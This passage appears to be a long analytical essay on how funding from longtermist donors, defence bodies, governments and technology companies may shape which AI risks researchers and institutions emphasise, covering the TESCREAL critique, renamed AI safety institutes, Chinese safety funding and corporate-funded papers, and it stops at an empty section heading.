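Gebru and Torres have good evidence that people in these circles founded and funded AI companies. Globaia lists more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to MIRI, early backing for DeepMind from Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, and a joint pledge of $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 by Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year of its founding.

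Thiel's donation to MIRI is better evidence of ideology than the investments in DeepMind and Anthropic. He could not profit from the donation, so he presumably made it because he liked what MIRI was doing. The investors in DeepMind and Anthropic may also have wanted to make money.

Money from outside the bundle soon far exceeded these sums. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached a reported $10 billion in 2023, ten times the founding pledge. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres writes that the race to AGI emerged out of the movement, which seems plausible. The 2024 paper's claim that the movement still drives the race is harder to believe, because commercial reasons were enough for Microsoft to want a share of ChatGPT. Gebru and Torres concede that many people building AGI don't hold these views.

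Jaiswal reports that Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Bankman-Fried and a few other current or former billionaires contributed tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL bundle. Donations can't make up most of that total, since even Moskovitz and Tuna's giving to all causes, including global health, comes to somewhat more than $5 billion. The rest must be something else, probably investment in companies. The money behind the warnings is therefore a small part of the total, and combining it with the other money makes the warnings look much better funded than they are.

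Globaia's guide also shows how easily money for warning about AI can be confused with money for building it. The guide labels a $5.16 million grant from Coefficient Giving as money for xAI, Musk's AI company. According to the accompanying note, the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. That centre published the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

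### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

The best-known objection to the acronym is that it groups together people who disagree on almost every important question in AI policy. Yudkowsky thinks AGI would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with current knowledge, and he wants an indefinite pause. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths among the sick and hungry. His firm, a16z, backs the super PAC Leading the Future.

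Gebru and Torres answer that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". People on both sides assume that a godlike machine is possible and important, and many of those who warn about one still want somebody to build a safe version. Bostrom, for example, argued in 2014 that misaligned AGI would mean doom by default but that people should still build an aligned one. Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and founded xAI three months later.

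Brennan, who is hostile to the acronym, accepts part of the critique. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, much as an outsider such as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. Torres (2023) points out in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, though Andreessen may have been joking.

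So the TESCREAL label helps identify people who take AGI seriously, but it's a poor guide to which risks they rank highest. Yudkowsky ranks extinction first, while Andreessen seems to fear delay more. Even among the AI researchers in the UCL survey who thought AGI inevitable, few named existential risk as a main worry.

Longtermist funders also have a mixed record on opposing the AI race. Coefficient Giving funds a lot of research on controlling AI, and some of its grantees want to slow development down. But Gebru and Torres's criticism is fair when applied to its grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, even if it isn't fair to the rest of the portfolio.

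### Worry without longtermism

Another reply is that many scientists came to fear AI without sharing the ideology. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering that helps technology companies. Price (2023) answered in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that those worried about the risk include some of the field's leading scientists, such as Stuart Russell, and that the editors had no comparable body of expertise behind them. He grants that major figures are on both sides.

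Price's reply shows that these scientists are eminent, but it doesn't show that they lack ties, because he doesn't discuss who funds them. Price has a tie himself, as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Globaia lists among the organisations associated with longtermism. Hinton and Bengio are independent of the big AI companies, but philanthropic money or longtermist friends could still have influenced them.

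Price's main argument, however, doesn't require anyone to be independent. He thinks the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 38,000 times that limit.

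Longtermism makes the most difference to how people rank extinction risks when extinction is very unlikely. Globaia reports Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 future digital people. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, someone who counted only the 8 billion people now alive would expect 8 deaths and could reasonably focus on other problems. Someone who counted Bostrom's future people would expect the loss of 10^49 lives and would put preventing extinction first. But at a 5% chance, the first person would expect 400 million deaths and would have reason for alarm without counting future people.

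Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is factual, since people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, and others worry more about something like climate change. That goes slightly too far, because Bristow and colleagues found that the camps also differ in their values. But those differences matter less as the probability of extinction rises.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on links to eugenics or on who funds AGI research. AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while a standard AI textbook describes an algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined purpose, and Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do this for a system meant to do everything. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

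### Does talk of extinction crowd out present-day harms?

To show displacement, a critic needs evidence that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

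Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of tests.

| Rating | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (0.00) | +0.25 (0.01) |
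| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, and mostly did not make them less worried about anything else. The exception was a 0.42-point fall in the impact rating, which narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger repeat. The margin of error in that repeat, estimated from the unadjusted p-value (0.45), was about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among people like those in the last study. Participants in that study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

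Commentators differ on how much this study shows. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, says it shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

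That last reading is right, because a participant can rate two risks 9 out of 10 each, but a foundation that spends $10 million on one risk can't spend the same money on another. The participants were also members of the public who read a few headlines once, whereas Gebru and Torres are mainly concerned with what billionaires, companies and governments do over many years.

Extinction messages may not move the public much in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as job losses. Messages that mobilise no one could still take up airtime, but they are unlikely to win a contest for public support.

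Funding could show displacement more directly, but the available grants don't. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Ford's support for both groups grew, though they might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

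Longtermist funding also displaces money for work on present-day harms only if the donor would otherwise have paid for that work. Coefficient Giving's leaders are often sceptical of regulating those harms, so they probably wouldn't have spent the money on discrimination research, though they might well have spent it on malaria. If longtermism has taken money from anyone, it is more likely to have been global health charities than researchers on algorithmic bias.

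Gebru and Torres's most concrete case of lost funding involves Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although large models perform poorly in those languages. This is good evidence that hype about general-purpose AI can reduce funding for specialised work. But the investors were impressed by big companies' products rather than afraid of AI, so the case doesn't show that warnings about extinction lost Lesan any funding.

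Some critics reply that warnings about extinction cause the hype around AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into separate causal claims and finds a simpler explanation: ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and the rapid development that followed increased concern about extinction. The paper grants that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms, but they can do that with or without talk of extinction.

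The best evidence of displacement comes from governments, but it is thin. Of the four roundtables on risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three dealt with topics related to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness. But without concern about extreme risks, the summit might not have happened. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in the same weeks, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also told policymakers not to let fears of extinction distract them from nearer dangers, so at least some legislators were guarding against displacement.

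### The same accusation from Palantir

In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies, made a similar accusation with the opposite political aim. The Free Press Journal reports that he called effective altruism the ideological force behind the AI safety movement and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Bankman-Fried as a warning, since Bankman-Fried promised to spend his fortune protecting humanity and then went to prison for stealing billions from his customers.

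Bankman-Fried's case shows that a fraudster can use the language of effective altruism. Sankar would need evidence about the movement's other members to show that they are insincere, and the people he was answering are poor examples of insincerity. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind the same month because he feared that humanity was running out of time. They may be wrong, but it's hard to see what they gained. Sankar has an interest too, because Palantir would probably bear some of the cost of strict AI rules.

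Sankar also disagrees with Gebru and Torres about the effect of the warnings. Gebru and Torres think the language of safety helps AI companies escape accountability, while Sankar fears it will put AI under tighter control. Both could be right if the warnings lead to strict rules about extreme risks and weak ones about discrimination or fraud. Comparing the harms that AI laws covered before and after 2023 could test this.

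## National-security funding and risk framed as geopolitical competition

The suspicion Sankar directs at effective altruists can also be directed at his own opposition to strict AI rules, since Palantir's customers include armed forces and intelligence agencies. More generally, critics of the defence industry say that analysts who take money from defence ministries, security agencies or donors with defence investments will rank losing an AI race to a rival state, cyberattacks and new weapons above all other risks.

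Analysts who call competition with China the greatest AI risk might mean different things. Some fear that China will build powerful AI before the United States does, and they usually want to speed up. Others fear that both countries will neglect safety because each is trying to be first, and they want to slow down. Defence ministry funding gives analysts a reason to emphasise the danger of losing the race, but no obvious reason to warn against racing.

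### Eric Schmidt's commission and its successor

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is one of the best-documented cases. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020 and served from 2018 to 2021 on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise the government. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, reports that he warned policymakers, often in Cold War terms, that China's AI industry was a competitive and antidemocratic threat. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the commission boasted on Twitter that many of its recommendations had affected legislation almost immediately.

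Schmidt had a financial stake in the subject. EPIC reports that he filed a 38-page disclosure of his interests when he joined the commission, far longer than those of the other commissioners, and that the government withheld all of it from people who requested it. A later form that the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) published when he testified there lists him as a director, officer or adviser of companies including SandboxAQ, which develops AI and quantum technology, and Rebellion Defense, which makes software for the military.

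In October 2021 Schmidt launched a private successor to the commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from his family's foundation. Its announced board included Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence who had co-chaired the commission, and Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021). Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, now runs the project. Funding moved from Congress to Schmidt's foundation, while many of the leading people and their main theme stayed the same. This looks more like selection than influence, since Schmidt was paying people who already agreed with him.

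The Tech Transparency Project also accuses Schmidt of pursuing personal and business connections with the Chinese AI industry while he was warning about it. Those connections can't explain his warnings, though they may make him a hypocrite, because someone who wants Chinese partners has a reason to sound friendly towards China. His American investments explain the warnings better, since he owned stakes in American AI companies while urging the government to spend more on AI.

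EPIC reports that Schmidt's project also published a blog post describing protective AI regulation as a product of "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". More recently, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for the project's newsletter, discussed safety as a subject of negotiation between Washington and Beijing. Lee notes that the two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but that neither agreed to slow anything down. This approach to safety is unsurprising from a project founded to strengthen American competitiveness, but a single newsletter doesn't show how its staff rank the risks.

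### Think tanks with several kinds of donor

Analysts at security think tanks often depend on the same philanthropists as researchers who study extinction risk. RAND, which has worked for the US military since the 1940s, published *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) through a centre that studies how technology changes the competition between states. The centre paid for the work with its own income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, according to *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.

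Other think tanks are closer to the arms industry. Flournoy co-founded one of them, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose published donor lists have included defence contractors. A survey that grouped RAND, CSET and CNAS under "national security" would therefore hide whether respondents' institutions were funded by arms companies or by donors worried about extinction.

RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. This may well be true, but donors can still increase the number of reports on great-power competition by paying for them, just as foundations can increase the number of papers on extinction risk.

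### Pentagon grants to universities

The US Department of Defense was arguably the first major investor in AI, and it asked for $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied how the department describes the research it wants. They downloaded 46,175 calls for grant proposals from a US government website, of which 9,292 came from the department, and built a searchable collection from the 7,187 of these that were available as PDFs, dated 2007 to 2023. They used software to sort the documents by topic and find programmes that recur every year, then read selected calls closely.

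Widder and colleagues found that even calls for "basic" research, which is supposed to have no application in mind, direct applicants towards military uses. One fellowship is for "ambitious 'blue sky' research" but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army programme for historically Black colleges suggests that research on laser sensing could support artillery targeting. The researchers also describe a recurring formula in which the Pentagon praises a technology's progress and then names a remaining problem, which justifies another round of funding.

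Some universities depend heavily on military funding. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense. It distinguishes weapons research from other military research, but counts an autonomous tactical vehicle called "Crusher" as non-weapons research because the university did not attach any weapons to it.

The study is good evidence that the Pentagon tries to influence what academics work on, but weaker evidence about what they believe. Widder and colleagues call their analysis indicative rather than comprehensive, and they examined calls for proposals, not the grants awarded or the recipients' opinions. A computer scientist who receives money to improve target recognition could still think discrimination is the worst risk from AI.

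*The LLM Mirage* (2026) ends with a statement by its researchers, who had support from the Department of Defense, among other sources. They write that their position as US researchers working on AI and national security "shapes our emphasis" on American regulators and great-power competition. Researchers rarely describe this effect on themselves. But they also treat claims about national security as contested political arguments, and ask which communities benefit from controls on computing power. If their position influenced them, it seems to have affected their choice of subject more than their conclusions.

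### Two governments rename their safety institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments each renamed the institute they had set up to test advanced AI and changed its stated priorities. These cases show what the same institution said before and after its sponsor's priorities changed. The table draws on a letter to Parliament from Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, and on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

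| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025) |
| Risks named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, AI acting without human control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign influence through rivals' AI |
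| Risks left out | Bias and freedom of speech, explicitly | Bias and loss of control, neither of which it mentions |
| New tasks | Studying criminal misuse with the Home Office | Assessing rivals' AI and the state of international competition; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |

The British change mostly affected work on present-day harms. Kyle wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and he kept loss of control on the institute's agenda, citing the *International AI Safety Report* led by Yoshua Bengio. When the government announced the change, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government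 agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the power of technology companies, saw the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI.

The British institute's publications partly support Hogarth. Its first published tests of AI models, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents, and ways to get around safeguards. It had also examined bias in language models, which Kyle's letter ruled out as a focus. In July 2025, five months after it was renamed, the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, so it was still funding work on the risk that AI escapes human control.

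The American institute's publications changed more. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published the results of pre-release tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025, under its new name, it published an evaluation that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost and security, and measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The institute published this evaluation within four months of the Department of Commerce asking for assessments of rivals' AI.

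Observers disagree about how much the American change mattered. MacKenzie described it as the same core mission under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement by an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. *Position* (2026) notes that each change of name had its own cause, but finds that together they moved public attention away from checking AI for catastrophic risks before release.

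The new names may also have brought public language closer to what officials already thought. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a column whose writers had spoken privately to President Biden's senior officials. Those officials talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the column reports that in private they calculated every move to keep China from winning. If so, the Biden administration ranked losing to China as the top risk even as it founded a safety institute.

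A sponsor can also change its priorities because of new evidence. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that senior Trump officials mocked AI safety but took it more seriously after Anthropic briefed the administration in 2026 on the capabilities of its Mythos model. Gewirtz is describing a rival administration, but that administration also signed an agreement with Beijing to discuss AI, which fits his account. None of this shows what the institutes' scientists believed, since a scientist at the British institute could have changed projects in February 2025 and still thought bias was the most important risk.

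### Surveys of security experts and engineers

No published study appears to compare how security-funded authors and other authors rank the risks of AI. The nearest evidence is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro calls the survey the first of its kind. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the institute collected confidential answers to 70 questions from 111 people, including retired generals or admirals and former under secretaries.

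The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. This suggests that security officials care about more than winning. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the respondents also feared regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators, because the government depends on AI companies for expertise and cannot verify their claims.

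The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the survey. The headline result suits the institute, so a critic who distrusts the Pentagon's surveys should be equally wary of this one. The survey also had no comparison group of experts outside government, a majority of whom might have answered in the same way.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 47% of the 111 respondents had worked at the Department of Defense, 36% at the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. The percentages for all the listed departments add up to 196%, so the average respondent had worked in about two of them. That makes it hard to tell which employer, if any, influenced an answer.

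An earlier RAND survey did compare people inside and outside the defence industry. It questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, a U.S. Department of Defense filing, shows that two Pentagon offices paid for the work. ExecutiveGov reports that RAND found no unbridgeable gap between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and that engineers at defence contractors, engineers at Silicon Valley companies and graduates of leading computer science departments had similar attitudes to military AI. All three groups regarded cyberattacks, China and Russia as threats, but they were rating threats to the United States, not risks from AI.

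CSET notes that RAND's survey had a response rate of only 1.1%, which implies that RAND invited about 107,000 people. CSET's own survey of professionals with AI skills got 164 responses, a rate of 1.4%, and found that 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon projects and 40% felt neutral. Engineers who dislike the military may be less likely to answer questions about it, so either survey could have missed a real divide.

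Many people who don't receive defence money also want the US to win the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* found strong agreement among 2,000 Americans that AI is a contest the country must win. Company executives told senators much the same in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed those hearings and identified a theme of "AI nationalism" in testimony from witnesses including Sam Altman.

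AI companies have a commercial reason to talk about losing to China, because they compete with cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examined what they told the Trump administration as it prepared its AI plan, and found that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security, which makes regulation look like it helps the enemy. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American companies had "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". An expert who ranks losing to China first could therefore be influenced by a defence grant or an employer's interest in market share, or could hold an opinion shared by much of the public.

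### Chinese funding and the work that survives

China is a useful comparison because the state there has far more control over who can fund AI safety research. According to a ChinaTalk essay of October 2026, independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion, so the shortage isn't due to a lack of wealth. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly choose approved causes such as health and education. Under a second law from the same year, foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner.

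Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American total. After the second law took effect, many Chinese nonprofits went from 80–90% foreign funding to 80–90% domestic funding. Even a foreign foundation with enough money to build an independent safety field in China would therefore struggle to do so.

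The largest institutions working on AI safety in China are government-owned or government-backed, and all of them have other priorities. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest to an exception. It publishes about a tenth of the Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models, but it also builds its own models. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a different kind of safety work sold by private companies. A company must get onto a government list before it can launch an AI product, and vendors charge for help with the paperwork.

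The essay's writer met many people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but expected to need a "real" job. If this impression is right, the shortage of money has limited careers in AI safety more than concern about it, and the number of professional safety researchers understates how many people in China worry. The field has still grown. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and that the research groups are concentrated at universities.

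Official rankings of AI risks match the state's interests. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on Newsweek, describes an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that lists six risks and puts regime security first. He feared that hostile forces would use foreign AI models to spread harmful messages. His list also included attacks on infrastructure and the use of AI in war.

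Experts within the Chinese system disagree with each other, however. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, seem genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. These experts may even have influenced Xi Jinping's thinking, in which case they shaped their sponsor's views. The association is a network of people who already had jobs elsewhere, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a platform for talking to foreigners that is not yet set up for much independent research.

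Chinese commentators also accuse Americans of acting out of self-interest. When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, the state tabloid Global Times accused him of a "hidden agenda" against China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg. The accusation has some basis, since his essay recommended keeping advanced American hardware from China. But Global Times belongs to a government that wants that hardware, so readers have as much reason to suspect its motives as his.

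### Knowledge of rivals and the danger of racing

Security analysts can reply that they worry about rival states because they know about them. An analyst who has spent twenty years tracking foreign hackers is better placed than a machine-learning professor to judge what those hackers would do with AI, and may have seen classified evidence. Her expertise is a good reason to trust her estimate of the chance of a serious cyberattack, but a weaker reason to trust her ranking of cyberattacks above discrimination or extinction, because the ranking also depends on her judgment of subjects she may not know.

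Rivalry can be dangerous even when analysts exaggerate it. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction, and the real race is mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that if the story takes hold, China may feel compelled to race even if it isn't doing so now.

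Suppose, for example, that racing does a country 3 units of harm through added accident risk, while holding back does it 10 units of harm if its rival races and none otherwise. If p is the chance that the rival is racing, the expected harm from holding back is 10p, so racing is the better choice whenever p is above 0.3. If an influential report raises a government's estimate of p from 0.2 to 0.4, that government will race. Its rival will see this and race too, which will make the report look correct. Governments therefore have good reason to ask who funded such a report, and to check its evidence regardless of the funder.

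Many experts outside the security world also worry about competition. The 272 experts in the Delphi study, who came from many kinds of employer, rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks. But in the University College London survey, almost nobody named geopolitics when asked for the one thing that worried them most. A list reminds people of risks they wouldn't have thought of unprompted, and some experts may see competition as a cause of the harms they named. The AI risk repository defines competitive dynamics as a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. Experts who had that definition in mind were worried about the race itself, so their ratings don't support the view that losing to China is the greatest danger.

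## Corporate funding and academic incentives in the publication record

Published papers show what research academics did, whereas the Pentagon's calls for proposals describe what a funder wants. Papers also often name who paid for the research, information that the expert surveys didn't collect. Several teams have therefore counted papers, authors and funders to find out how widely technology companies fund university research.

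### Faculty ties and the tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, studied 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards received at any point in their careers from 14 large technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the definition of a tie to include company funding for graduate study and any past job, including internships.

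Many professors published too little about their funding to be classified. The table shows the share with a corporate tie among those whose funding was known, and what the share would be for the whole group if none or all of the unclassified professors had such a tie.

| Professors | Tie | Known cases only | If no unknown case had a tie | If every unknown case did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | Grant or award | 52% | 29% | 73% |
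| Work on AI (135) | Grant or award | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| Published on AI ethics (49) | Grant or award | 58% | 39% | 71% |
| All computer science (267) | Any tie | 84% | 47% | 91% |
| Work on AI (135) | Any tie | 88% | 56% | 93% |
| Published on AI ethics (49) | Any tie | 97% | 65% | 98% |

The 97% figure is the most striking, but it comes from only 33 people. Professors with a Google award have a reason to mention it online, and those with nothing to list may post less, which would inflate the share among known cases. Abdalla and Abdalla also treated every CV as complete, so they did not count grants that professors left out. Their broad definition gives an old internship the same weight as a current grant.

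AI professors who had published on ethics were as likely as other AI professors to have received company grants (58% in both groups), so there is no sign here that companies singled out ethics researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 position papers on the effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a tie to a company.

They compare these companies with tobacco companies. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health researchers. They created a research fund, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 papers. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused any proposal that accepted that smoking was dangerous. Much of the money went to basic cancer biology, or to research on other possible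 causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Many of these studies were sound, but the fund could still distort the record by choosing which questions to study.

Technology companies also began paying for research on the ethics of AI as public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". But they admit that the analogy with tobacco companies is imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Documents released in lawsuits proved what tobacco companies intended. No such archive exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies mean to distort research. They chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because academics who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway them. That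 reaction may make readers look harder at a real problem, but it isn't evidence about how Google behaves.

Google has used the same reasoning against its critics. It questioned research by Campaign for Accountability because the group is funded by Oracle, which has an interest in hurting Google. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had once interned at Google, so he would count as having corporate ties under his own broad definition.

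### Papers that companies pay for

Companies' share of AI research has grown sharply. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. It also reports that industry's presence in the main archive of research on natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022.

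In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) identified the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They used Scopus, a database that extracts funders' names mainly from papers' acknowledgements. One researcher sorted the most common names by hand, and software matched the rest against the resulting list of companies. The share of papers funded by companies rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The fall may only mean that companies now publish more of their work on their own websites.

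| Funder named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | h5-index divided by papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public body or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with public or nonprofit funders and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages are the h5-index divided by the number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from a five-year period have at least 570 citations each. The citation threshold therefore differs between the three groups, and the ratio tends to fall as a group gets larger, even if the papers are equally good. For example, if ten papers have 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 citations, four of them have at least four citations, so the index is 4,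 or 40% of the papers. Adding ten more papers with the same citations raises the index to 6, which is only 30% of the papers. The group with public or nonprofit funders is five times as large as the company-funded group, so some of the gap between 12% and 4% comes from size.

Medians don't have this problem, and by median, company-funded papers still get about twice as many citations as papers with other funders. But this doesn't show that company money makes a paper more influential, because companies may choose researchers who are already widely cited. Funder type is also a weak predictor of how many citations a single paper will get. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which means that funding type accounts for about 1.8% of the variation (the square of the correlation), not the 13.3% they report.

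They also find that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another. The share of their citations that goes to other company-funded papers is 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups. However, publicly funded papers and papers with no funder cite their own group even more disproportionately. On this measure, company-funded research is no more of an echo chamber than publicly funded research.

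The count of company-funded papers could be too high. Despite the "Big Tech" in the title, the researchers counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit, including small firms, and the software may have matched some names wrongly. The count could also be too low, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funders, and companies often provide computing power or data instead of a grant. Company employees who write papers as part of their job may have no grant to acknowledge, so some of their papers probably ended up in the "unfunded" group.

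The study doesn't sort papers by which risks they discuss, or whether they discuss any, so a company-funded paper on discrimination counts the same as one on faster image recognition.

### Ties that papers leave out

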